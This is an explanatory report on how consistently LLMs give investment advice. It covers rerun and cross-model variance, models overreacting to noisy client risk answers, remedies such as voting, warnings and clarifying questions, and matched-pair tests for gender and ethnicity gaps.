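- Portfolio A: 30% stocks and 70% bonds
- Portfolio B: 60% stocks and 40% bonds
- Portfolio C: 90% stocks and 10% bonds

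The prompt included the expected return, volatility and worst historical loss of each, and an instruction not to refuse. All three models ran at the default temperature of 1.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same portfolio on all five runs | 89.2% | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.869 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Portfolio A recommended | 48.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |
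| Portfolio B recommended | 31.9% | 30.8% | 49.8% |
| Portfolio C recommended | 19.4% | 22.1% | 22.4% |

Most profiles got the same answer throughout, and no model moved a client between A and C. But when a client's answer did differ, the change was 30 points, or $60,000 on a $200,000 investment.

Fleiss's kappa measures how much more often runs agree than they would by chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. Two Gemini runs on the same profile agreed 95.8% of the time on average. If Gemini had assigned portfolios at random in its usual proportions, two runs would have agreed about 36.5% of the time. The excess is 59.3 points out of a possible 63.5, which gives a kappa of 0.934. The kappas for ChatGPT and Claude imply that two runs disagree about 5% and 8% of the time, respectively, compared with 4% for Gemini.

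The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in the recommendations, coded 1 to 3, into two parts:

ICC = variance between profiles ÷ (variance between profiles + variance between runs of the same profile)

Claude's ICC of 0.918 means that about 92% of the variation in its recommendations came from differences between clients and 8% from reruns. The ICC depends on how varied the clients are. Suppose rerunning a profile moves the stock share with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 6 points. If the clients' own average recommendations have a standard deviation of 20 points, the ICC is 400 ÷ 436, or 0.92. At a firm that serves mostly people like Robin, the standard deviation between clients might be only 8 points, and the ICC would fall to 64 ÷ 100, or 0.64, even though reruns vary just as much. Agliata and Hasso drew profiles from cautious savers with five-year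 goals to aggressive investors with thirty-year goals, so their ICCs are probably higher than a firm with a narrower range of clients would find.

Switching models changed the advice far more often than rerunning the same model. The three models' most frequent answers all matched for 72.9% of the client profiles. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2%, but Claude matched ChatGPT on only 74.4% and Gemini on 77.2%. Two runs of ChatGPT disagree about 5% of the time, so a client who moves from ChatGPT to Claude is roughly five times as likely to get a different portfolio as one who asks ChatGPT again.

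Claude recommended more stocks than ChatGPT for 253 clients and fewer for three. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended safer portfolios to clients saving for a child's education than to those saving for retirement, and Claude did the opposite. Averages can also hide large gaps for particular clients. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on almost everyone, but for a single 45-year-old man with a moderate attitude to risk, a $300,000 income and thirty years to invest, the fitted probability of Portfolio C was 4% with ChatGPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini.

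Suitability rules allow such differences between firms, but a client choosing a chat assistant is unlikely to know that they are also choosing an investment philosophy. Agreement between models does not show that their advice is good, either. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* found that most of the nine LLMs tested recommended safer portfolios than 190 professional advisers did for the same ten fictional clients, and that the extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility.

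Models from 2024 also differed in their default appetite for risk and in how consistently they answered. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three of them a broker's risk questionnaire 100 times each, telling them to answer as an investor. Gemini's answers never varied, while GPT's varied most and showed the highest average appetite for risk. Answering as an investor is a different task from advising one, so the study is limited evidence about the advice models give today.

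The Bond rerun figures are harder to interpret because Agliata and Hasso collected the first run on 8 May 2026 and the other four on 28 May, so any silent change to a model in those twenty days would count as rerun noise. There is some weak evidence that Claude changed. In a mid-May preprint of the paper, which used a single run per profile, Claude recommended Portfolio A to 31.5% of clients, against 27.8% in the five-run version. Moving to five runs raised agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini from 91.8% to 94.2%, as expected when a majority vote removes noise. But Claude agreed less with both, and its agreement with ChatGPT fell from 78.5% to 74.4%. The majority vote could also have caused Claude's shift if most of the borderline clients lean the same way. Comparing the first run with the later four would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

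### Gender and ethnicity in the same experiment

Agliata and Hasso used names such as Sarah Anderson and Jamal Washington to signal gender and ethnicity, and tested whether they changed the recommendations for clients with the same finances. Neither gender nor ethnicity had a detectable effect on ChatGPT's recommendations. Gemini showed no detectable effect of gender, but recommended slightly safer portfolios to clients with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. For the 45-year-old man described above, the probability of Portfolio C fell from 37% with a white name to between 27% and 29% with the others. Claude showed no detectable effect of ethnicity, but recommended more stocks to women than to matching men, with odds of a riskier portfolio 1.44 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) GPT-5.2 showed the opposite tendency when Choukhmane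 and colleagues added gender labels to prompts.

A test that finds no effect may have missed a small one. The smallest detectable effect is the difference a test would pick up 80% of the time if it existed. For ChatGPT, it was an odds ratio of 1.51 for gender and about 1.77 for each ethnic group. These would raise a 20% chance of a riskier portfolio to 27% and 31%, respectively. The tests could easily have missed somewhat smaller differences. Claude's smallest detectable effects were lower, at 1.30 for gender and about 1.45 for ethnicity, and Gemini's was 1.59 for ethnicity.

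The positive findings are also weaker than they look. The separate tests for each model use all 5,000 answers, but the five answers about each profile are nearly copies of one another. Agliata and Hasso correct for this where they pool the three models, but report no such correction for the separate tests. In the worst case, where the four extra runs add no information, the test statistics would be five times too large, and the true smallest detectable effects would be larger too. Dividing the statistics by five leaves neither Gemini's ethnicity effect nor Claude's gender effect statistically significant. The one-run preprint found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity, and the pooled test found no reliable difference between the models in how they treated gender or ethnicity.

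### What a choice of three portfolios hides

Asking models to choose one of three portfolios makes the results easy to count but distorts how much their advice varies. If a model's underlying stock allocation for a client varies between 50% and 70%, it will pick Portfolio B every time and appear consistent. If the allocation varies between 44% and 46%, it straddles the midpoint between A and B, so a two-point difference can become a 30-point jump.

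When models must give an exact figure, their answers change more often but by less. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) required seven newer models to return a single percentage, and two runs of the same prompt differed by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average. Free text seems to produce more variation. Choukhmane and colleagues ran prompts collected from ordinary users five times each and found a median standard deviation of 6.5 points in the recommended stock share. If the answers follow a bell curve, two clients who send the same words would differ by about 7 points on average, or $4,400 on Robin's $60,000.

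The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect. Ordinary users leave out facts, which the model must fill in, perhaps differently on each run, and a long reply has more room to diverge. The Bond prompt supplied every relevant fact and demanded a fixed format, and Agliata and Hasso acknowledge that real conversations are less orderly. Their 83% to 91.5% is therefore better evidence of how consistent a licensed firm's well-designed form would be than of how consistent a chat assistant is.

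### Fixing the version and storing answers

A firm can first fix the model version by asking the provider for one dated release instead of the newest one. This removes most deliberate drift, but the provider can still change the serving software and will eventually retire the release. The firm also goes without improvements until it upgrades, and it needs to test each upgrade because many clients' recommendations may change on the same day.

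To get identical output as well, the provider or the firm must run the model with calculations that don't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this works, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced such a mode for a widely used serving system. This slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the SGLang mode at about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a system that produced 931 word-pieces a second for eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) found speed losses of up to 74% and proposes filling every batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries instead. An advice firm with modest traffic might accept such slowdowns, but a general chat service has little reason to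 impose them on everyone.

Even perfect repeatability would guarantee the same answer only to the same text. If Sam writes "I'm 42" and Robin writes "I am 42", their prompts differ, so they could get different answers.

Stored answers deal with that problem if the firm files them by the client's facts instead of the client's wording. When Sam's facts match Robin's, Sam gets the same recommendation without a model running. Running each of the 17,496 possible Bond profiles five times would take a manageable 87,480 requests to a model, not many more than the 77,014 that Bakshi and colleagues sent for their audit. But the firm would then have a robo-adviser that follows a table of rules written by an LLM, and it would lose the ability to respond to anything the table leaves out.

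Real clients rarely match exactly, so the firm must also group them into bands, and a client with $49,900 may fall into a different band from one with $50,100. If the two bands are assigned different portfolios, these nearly identical clients receive advice 30 points apart, a much clearer breach of the individual fairness bound than a little random noise would cause. Stored answers also go out of date when interest rates move. They have fewer drawbacks as a record of past advice. Khatchadourian and Franco's logs include the prompt, the reply, the model's settings and the version of each source document.

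### Repeated voting

Another remedy is to run the prompt several times and give the client the most common answer. How well this works depends on how close the client is to a boundary.

Take a borderline client who gets Portfolio A on 90% of runs and B on the other 10%. If Robin and Sam are both such clients and each gets one run, they receive different portfolios when one draws A and the other B, in either order:

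2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

With five runs each, Robin gets B only if it comes up at least three times, which has a probability of about 0.86%. The chance that the two clients get different portfolios falls to 2 × 0.9914 × 0.0086, or about 1.7%. The firm can get the same result for less than five times the computing cost by stopping as soon as one portfolio has come up three times, which would take 3.3 runs on average for this client.

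If a client gets A on only 60% of runs, two such clients with one run each will get different answers 48% of the time. A majority vote over five runs picks A with a probability of about 68%, so the chance of a difference is still 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. Reducing that chance to 1.7% would take nearly 140 runs per client. If each client gets A on exactly 50% of runs, no number of votes reduces the chance of a difference.

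Voting therefore helps most with the clients who needed it least. It also doesn't resolve the differences between models, since the 72.9% agreement in the Bond experiment already came from majority votes. A firm could let several models vote together, but ChatGPT and Gemini agreed 94% of the time, so they would nearly always outvote Claude, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude was wrong.

When a recommendation is a percentage, the firm can average several runs. Averaging five runs reduces a standard deviation of 6.5 points to 2.9, and the typical gap between two identical clients from about 7 points to about 3. However, the average may be a figure that appeared in none of the replies, and a firm in the EU must still write a suitability report that explains it.

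The split in the votes is also useful. If all five votes are for B, the firm can recommend it with some confidence that another run would agree. If three are for A and two for B, the firm knows that the client's facts, as the model has them, don't decide between the two. Issuing the majority answer would then hide a choice that the firm or the client could make openly, perhaps after one more question about what Robin wants the money for.

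## The same client answering the risk question twice

Sampling variance comes from the software, and a firm can reduce it without involving the client. Changes in the client's own answers, such as Robin's shift from "moderate" to "cautious" within a month, cause more variation in the advice. Bakshi and colleagues designed their October 2026 audit to measure how far such shifts move the advice. These shifts matter because LLMs rely on a client's stated risk tolerance more than on any other fact.

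### How often people change their answer

The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF) interviewed a panel of US households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, people chose the statement closest to the financial risk they would take when saving or investing. The four options ranged from no risk, through average and above-average risk, to substantial risk in the hope of substantial returns. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% of respondents chose a different statement in 2009, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 would mean the 2007 answers did not help predict the 2009 ones.

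The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. The average answer rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale, which rules out a large common shift. But real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Retests over shorter and calmer periods give higher correlations, but still not very high ones. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, studied 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin and retested some of them after six months. Bakshi and colleagues used data from 171 of the retested people, who had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by at least two points. *A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance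 Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.59 for 365 US adults who answered the SCF question itself twice, six months apart.

The largest body of evidence points to about the same level. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents, using a model that separates measurement error from real change. Self-reported willingness to take risks had a reliability of 0.61, meaning about 61% of the variation in answers reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. The measures also cover risks such as driving and health, so the figure is only a guide for money questions. Still, 0.6 looks like a fair estimate for a single risk question, and some of the noise implied by the SCF panel's 0.47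 is probably real change.

### Seven models, 800 households and one changed answer

Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the SCF panel, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each profile listed the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one answer. Each household had two profiles, which differed only in whether the answer was from 2007 or 2009. A typical client was 46, with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, and was willing to take average risks. The model was prompted to act as a financial adviser and reply with a single number, the percentage to hold in stocks.

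The main result is the swing, the average change in recommended stock share between a person's two answers. The researchers also ran each prompt twice for the first 200 households to measure how much of the swing is sampling variance. All figures below are in percentage points of stock share.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing where the answer changed | Same prompt twice | Change per answer level |
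|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

About six in ten people gave the same answer both times, so the average swing in recommended stock share is smaller across all households than among those whose answer changed. Depending on the model, 23% to 35% of households saw their recommended stock share move by 20 points or more. Among clients in Robin's age group (40 to 59) whose answer changed, the average move was 29 points, or about $17,500 on savings of $60,000. Even if a firm eliminated sampling variance, it could still give such a client two very different portfolios because the client's answer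 changed.

The models also react more strongly to the risk answer than investors do. In the same panel, when households' answers differ by one level and other facts are equal, the share they hold in stocks differs by about 10 percentage points. The models' recommendations move 1.9 to 2.7 times as far. This is weak evidence of overreaction, because households are slow to rearrange their savings and part of the gap may be good advice. Bakshi and colleagues draw no conclusion from it, and they do not claim that LLMs advise worse than people. A human adviser who tied portfolios tightly to one answer would produce the same swing, but nobody can show a human adviser the same client twice with only that answer changed.

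To see how the models turn risk ratings into portfolios, the researchers also described 100 households from the 2022 survey to them eleven times each, once for every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended stock share rose by 5 to 8 percentage points for each one-point increase in the rating, and was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0 for the same clients. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth. The stock shares that similar households actually hold range only from 26% to 37% across the scale.

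### Checks on the result

The swing did not shrink in the Basel and Berlin retest, which had no crisis between the two tests, so the 2008 crisis does not seem to explain it. The change in rating alone moved the recommendations by 11.2 to 17.7 points. However, those profiles contained little besides the rating, because the public data omit wealth and exact age.

Rewording the prompt also made little difference to how sensitive a model was to a slip in the client's answer, even when the new wording told it to act as a fiduciary in the client's best interest. The researchers tried that instruction on 100 households, along with a description in the client's own voice and a request for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. Each rewording changed a model's swing by between −1.4 and +2.5 points compared with the original prompt.

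Setting the temperature to zero had no detectable effect. The swing ranged from 12.1 to 17.6 points across models, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 points for the same households at the default temperature. Some providers may ignore the setting for models that reason before replying, but the result is consistent with the small differences between two runs of the same prompt.

### How much should the advice move?

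If Robin has really become more cautious, the advice should change, and ignoring the April answer would also make it unsuitable. Classical test theory, which psychologists use to judge questionnaires, can help work out how much weight one answer deserves. Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, applies it to client risk questionnaires, treating each score as a true score plus measurement error. Nobody can observe the true score, but if a person could answer thousands of times, the average would come close to it.

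For the risk question this gives:

answer = attitude + noise

If the noise in Robin's March answer is unrelated to the noise in April's, the two answers share only Robin's attitude. The retest correlation then equals the reliability, ρ (rho), which was 0.47 in the SCF panel. An adviser also knows Robin's age, income and savings, which alone predict 21% of the variation in people's answers (R² = 0.21).

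Suppose the total variation in answers is 100 units. Attitude accounts for 47 of them and noise for 53. The facts already predict 21 of the 47 units of attitude, which leaves 26 that the adviser can learn only by asking. When the adviser looks at how far Robin's answer departs from what the facts suggest, it therefore sees 26 units of attitude mixed with 53 units of noise. The share worth believing is 26 ÷ 79, or in general:

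weight on the answer = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The adviser's best estimate is then:

estimated attitude = prediction from the facts + 0.33 × (answer − prediction from the facts)

If the facts predicted nothing, the weight would equal the reliability. If they predicted 47% of the variation, the weight would be zero, since the answer would add only noise.

In Robin's case, we can number the four SCF statements from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk) and suppose that Robin's facts predict an answer of 2 (average risk). In March Robin chooses 2, so the estimate is 2. In April Robin feels cautious and, because the scale has nothing between "average" and "none", chooses 1. The estimate falls by a third of a level, to 2 + 0.33 × (1 − 2) = 1.67.

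If each risk level changes the stock share by 28 points, which is typical of four of the seven models, an adviser that fully accepts the April answer cuts Robin's stock share from 60% to 32%. An adviser that gives the answer less weight cuts it to about 51%. If Robin still wants to double the money by 67 and has the same limit on losses, the suitable range is about 45% to 67%. The 51% recommendation is within that range, while the 32% recommendation is well below it. The two recommendations differ by more than $11,000 of Robin's savings.

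### What the benchmark assumes

Bakshi and colleagues used this weight to work out how far each model's advice would have moved if the model had discounted the answers. This benchmark depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, income and other facts.
- The model's stock share rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
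- The retest correlation measures reliability.
- A model that has been told the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the client's true attitude.

The straight line is a simplification, since some models drop to no stocks for the most cautious clients. The last assumption is the hardest to check. The researchers first calculated the benchmark from each model's ordinary replies, but if a model had already discounted the client's answer, this would have discounted it twice. So they added a line to the prompt saying that almost everyone gives the same answer a couple of years later, and recalculated the benchmark from the new replies.

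Telling the models that the answer was very reliable changed little. Without that line, five models responded to the answer at 96% to 100% of the strength they showed with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 77%. Under the theory, they should have responded at 33%, given a reliability of 0.47. On this basis, the models' recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have.

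If a model ignored the added line and kept discounting the answer, the benchmark is too low and the excess is overstated. If it took the line as a request to give the answer extra weight, the excess is understated. The replies don't distinguish these cases. The benchmark also compares each model only with its own way of turning risk attitude into advice, so it does not show the right stock share for anyone, and Bakshi and colleagues don't claim to know it.

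### The excess at higher reliability

The estimate depends heavily on how reliable the answer is. The table shows how many times further the advice moved than the benchmark, for a range of assumed reliabilities.

| Assumed reliability | Weight on the answer | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (SCF panel, two years) | 0.33 | 2.4 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 (Basel and Berlin, six months) | 0.46 | 1.8 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
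| 0.60 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

Frey and colleagues found an average test-retest reliability of 0.68 over six months for 22 self-report measures. Several of those measures are long questionnaires, so 0.68 overstates the reliability of a single question. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question that reaches 0.80. If the benchmark were 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would no longer be clearly above it, though the other six models still would.

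The row for 0.60 is probably the most useful, because that value is close to both the six-month result for the same SCF question and the pooled estimate that separates error from real change. If 0.60 is right, most of the models react about twice as strongly as the answer justifies, and the headline range of 2.4 to 3.3 is too high. The swing of 10.5 to 16.3 points doesn't depend on this value.

### Younger clients get the least steady advice

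Averaged over the seven models, the swing was 20.4 percentage points for households under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people change their answers more often: 53% of eligible households under 40 did so, against 34% of the oldest group. The models' recommendations also change more when a young client's answer changes. Each extra point on the 0-to-10 scale added 8.4 percentage points of stocks for clients under 40 and 5.2 for those 60 and over, mainly because the models limit how much an older client should hold. At a rating of 10, the average stock share was 85% for the younger group and 55% for the older one.

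Among households of similar age, income and education, tenfold higher net worth went with a swing only 0.8 points smaller, which could easily be chance. Age kept its effect, with the swing 2.5 points smaller per decade. Without these adjustments, wealth seems to matter almost as much as age, with a swing of 17.1 points in the poorest third of households and 11.2 in the richest. But the poorest third were also younger, with a median age of 40 against 55. The audit excludes households with under $5,000 in financial assets, so the evidence does not cover the poorest clients.

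Part of the difference by age is defensible. A long horizon lets a 30-year-old hold anything from very few stocks to nearly all stocks, so a true change in attitude to risk should move that client's portfolio further than a retiree's. But random variation in the client's answers also moves the portfolio further. Whether this leaves young clients worse off depends on what they do with the advice and how markets turn out, which Bakshi and colleagues did not measure.

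### Warning the model that the answer is noisy

A firm can add a warning to the prompt at almost no cost. The researchers tested a sentence saying that the answers are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The warning cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A smaller swing alone does not show that the advice improved, since identical advice for everyone would have no swing. The researchers therefore divide the swing by the spread, which is the standard deviation of recommendations across different clients. An adviser with a swing of 15 points and a spread of 30 has a ratio of 0.5. If it halves every difference between its recommendations, both figures halve and the ratio stays at 0.5. The ratio falls only if the swing shrinks relative to the spread.

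Without the warning, the ratio was between 0.46 and 0.56 for the first 200 households, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 under the benchmark. The warning clearly lowered it for four models, most for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 0.46 to 0.28. With the warning, these models gave less weight to the client's answer and more to the client's age.

As a serious side effect, the warning raised the average recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and lowered it by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two boldest levels. The models moved everyone towards a standard middle portfolio, whereas the benchmark moves each client towards what that client's own facts suggest and hardly changes the average. For a client who has $60,000 and refuses all risk, the warning raises the recommended amount in stocks from $2,400 to $13,200. If stocks then fell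 by 30%, the client would lose $3,960 instead of $720.

The warning worked even less well for the Basel and Berlin profiles, which gave the models few other facts. It reduced the swing for most models but also narrowed the spread, so the ratio didn't fall for any of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised its average recommendation by 16 points. The narrowing fits the theory, since an adviser with no other information can only move everyone towards the middle.

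### Asking more questions

If one answer is noisy, an adviser can ask several questions and average the answers. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* equally good questions:

reliability of the average = *n* × ρ ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Averaging the answers to three questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, gives a reliability of 1.41 ÷ 1.94, or 0.73. In the earlier illustration, averaging would cut the noise from 53 units to about 18 and leave the attitude unchanged. The weight on the averaged answer would rise from 0.33 to 26 ÷ 44, or about 0.60.

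The formula assumes that every question measures the same attitude and that the errors are independent, which is not fully true of real questionnaires. The 365 US adults who answered the SCF question twice also completed a standard scale of 13 multiple-choice questions, which had a retest correlation of 0.74. The formula predicts 0.95 for 13 questions as reliable as the SCF one, and 0.81 for three. Some people's attitudes will have changed in the six months, and adding questions cannot correct for that. A temporary mood may also affect all the answers a person gives in one sitting.

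Even so, 0.74 is clearly better than 0.59, and Bagaïni and colleagues also found measures with several questions considerably more reliable than single ones. The kind of question matters too. When the same adults chose between a secure income and a gamble that could double or cut it, the retest correlation was only 0.30. A firm that replaced its question about attitudes with a few hypothetical gambles would probably get less consistent answers.

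Bakshi and colleagues added three questions to the Basel and Berlin profiles, about how likely the client would be to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models, but the spread fell about as much, and the average recommendation dropped by 6 to 12 points. These questions concern particular products and don't all measure the same attitude, so the result is weak evidence of how a proper scale would perform. It does show that adding questions to a prompt can make advice more cautious without making it noticeably steadier.

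For returning clients, the adviser can average the answers it already has. If Robin chose 2 in March and 1 in April, it would use 1.5, and the stock share would move half as far. If Robin's risk tolerance really has changed, though, Robin would need to repeat the new answer several times before the average came close to it. *PreFER* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which a robo-adviser shows the client a series of possible investments, has the client score each one and updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion after every score.

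### Asking about the change

A warning or an average treats every changed answer alike, so it also makes the advice less responsive to clients who have really changed their minds. A human adviser who noticed that Robin's answer had changed would ask why, as ESMA recommends. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether asking also makes an LLM's advice more consistent.

The researchers used 200 of the SCF households and showed the model each client's previous answer. In one scenario, the client repeated that answer. In the other two, the client chose a statement one level away, and the adviser then asked a fixed question about whether the new answer reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one of these two scenarios, the client replied that the new answer was a mistake and the old one still held. In the other, the client confirmed the change. The researchers wrote all the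 replies in advance and settled their analysis plan before collecting any data.

A good adviser should ignore a mistake and follow a real change. The unwanted swing is how far the advice moved after a mistake, and the wanted response is how far it moved in the right direction after a real change. Both are averages over the seven models, in percentage points.

| What the model received | Unwanted swing | Wanted response |
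|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the noise warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The same question and reply within one prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The 33.5-point swing is much larger than those in the main audit because every client's answer changed here. The warning roughly halved both the unwanted swing and the wanted response. The clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted swing and slightly strengthened the wanted response. Every model improved in this way. The question and reply worked almost as well within a single prompt, so the improvement came from the extra information rather than the conversation itself. The test of 28,000 requests cost about $60, or a fifth of a cent each, so cost is no reason for a firm to avoid it.

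As a side effect, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients who had repeated their old answer, which was enough to fail one of the tests the researchers had set in advance.

The result is a best case because the client in the script always knows whether the answer was a mistake and says so plainly, and the adviser always asks. The test therefore shows that the models can use a clear explanation, but not how often people can give one. The adviser lists "uncertainty" as a possible reason for a changed answer, and it may be the most common one, but no scenario includes a client who is unsure. Some clients may also go back to their old answer to seem consistent. The method needs an earlier answer to compare with, so it can't help Sam, who is new to the service, unless Sam's answer conflicts with something else in the profile.

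### When a correction overrides the client

Discounting an answer means acting on something other than what the client said. Grable separates risk capacity, an objective assessment of how large a loss someone could withstand, from risk tolerance, their willingness to take a chance on a bad outcome. An adviser can work out much of Robin's capacity from salary, savings and years to retirement. Willingness is up to Robin, who may prefer safety for reasons that don't appear in a financial profile.

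The argument for giving Robin's answer less weight is that a ticked box is only evidence of what Robin wants. If Robin misread the statements or had just seen a frightening headline, following the answer closely doesn't respect Robin's wishes either. *One Size Fits None* (2026) notes that people tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, so advice that mirrors the answer may be unsuitable even when it seems to match the client.

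But the benchmark's correction replaces part of Robin's answer with a prediction, the answer that people of similar age, income and education usually give. If that prediction is 2, Robin's choice of "no risk" counts as 1.67, and no single answer could get Robin treated as somebody who refuses all risk. This fixes a mistake if the client ticked the wrong box, but overrides the client if the caution is real. One answer can't show which the adviser is doing, so Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that steadier advice is better for every client.

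Mistakenly raising the stock share of a client who refused all risk exposes them to losses they had ruled out, while mistakenly lowering a bold client's share gives up some expected growth. A firm might therefore reasonably discount bold answers more readily than cautious ones, though the formula treats them the same.

Asking the client avoids most of this conflict. The reliability of 0.47 applies to a single, unchecked answer. Once Robin has seen both answers, understood the difference and confirmed that "no risk" is right, neither that figure nor the weight of 0.33 applies. A firm then has little justification for putting 22% of Robin's money in stocks, although it should still explain that the savings may not double by 67.

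If the client can't or won't clarify, the firm still has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the firm calculate any reduction in its own software, where staff can check the arithmetic, instead of asking the LLM to be sceptical and accepting whatever shift results. The firm should also be able to explain the reduction to the client. In the EU, the suitability report for a client who had refused all risk would have to justify a 22% stock share, and "clients often change their answers" would be a poor explanation if this client's answers had been consistent.

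## Clients with matching finances who differ in gender, race or wording

Financial advice should take into account a client's answer about risk, even if that answer is unreliable. Once the adviser knows the client's finances and goals, gender, race and wording usually shouldn't affect the advice. Researchers test whether they do by changing one of these details and keeping everything else the same.

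### How a matched-pair test works

The tester writes a client profile, copies it and changes a single detail in the copy. Robin's profile might open with "I am a man" in one version and "I am a woman" in the other, with the same salary, savings and limit on losses in both. Each version goes to the model in a fresh conversation. The tester subtracts one recommended stock share from the other, does the same for many other profiles and averages the results:

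average gap = average over all pairs of (stock share for version A − stock share for version B)

The two prompts in each pair differ in only one detail, so a gap in the advice that persists over many pairs must come from that detail. The test can't show whether the detail should affect the advice.

A difference between the answers given to one matched pair of clients is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because answers vary from run to run even when the prompt is the same. In the reruns by Choukhmane and colleagues, the recommended stock share had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With that much noise, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 6.5 × √2, or 9.2 points. Averaging over *n* pairs divides this by √*n*, so the average gap from 100 pairs is typically off by about 0.9 points.

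To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level, a gap must be about 2.8 times that typical error. Detecting a gap of 1.8 points therefore takes about 200 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes more than 2,000. Running one pair hundreds of times only shows whether the model treats that client differently.

### Prompts written by 1,000 people

Choukhmane's team used prompts written by real people instead of invented profiles. People's descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% gave a dollar amount. After the researchers removed AI-written and overly vague answers, 952 of the 1,000 respondents remained.

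The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to at most 90, repeating the same steps for every year of each life:

1. The software draws a prompt at random from respondents of similar age, income and job status.
2. It replaces the age, income and savings in the prompt with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 replies in up to 200 words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for each type of investment.
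5. The simulation draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns, which determine what the person has the following year.

In one example, a 25-year-old wrote about an income of $75,000 and savings of $80,000. The model received the same text with the age changed to 26, the income to $68,810 and the savings to $24,380.

The researchers ran the whole simulation twice, once with each group's prompts. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in both runs, so the gaps between the groups come from the prompts and the model's replies to them.

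| Prompts from | Wealth at age 60, compared with the other group | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) lower than with men's prompts | Average stock share 2.94 points lower |
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) lower than with prompts from people who got all five right | Average stock share 1.64 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) lower than with AI users' prompts | Total saving 4.3% lower |

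The dollar figures compare average wealth, while the percentages appear to compare average log wealth, which is probably why they don't rise in step. The simulated people also follow the advice exactly for almost four decades, which hardly anyone would do, so the gaps measure differences in the advice rather than in actual wealth.

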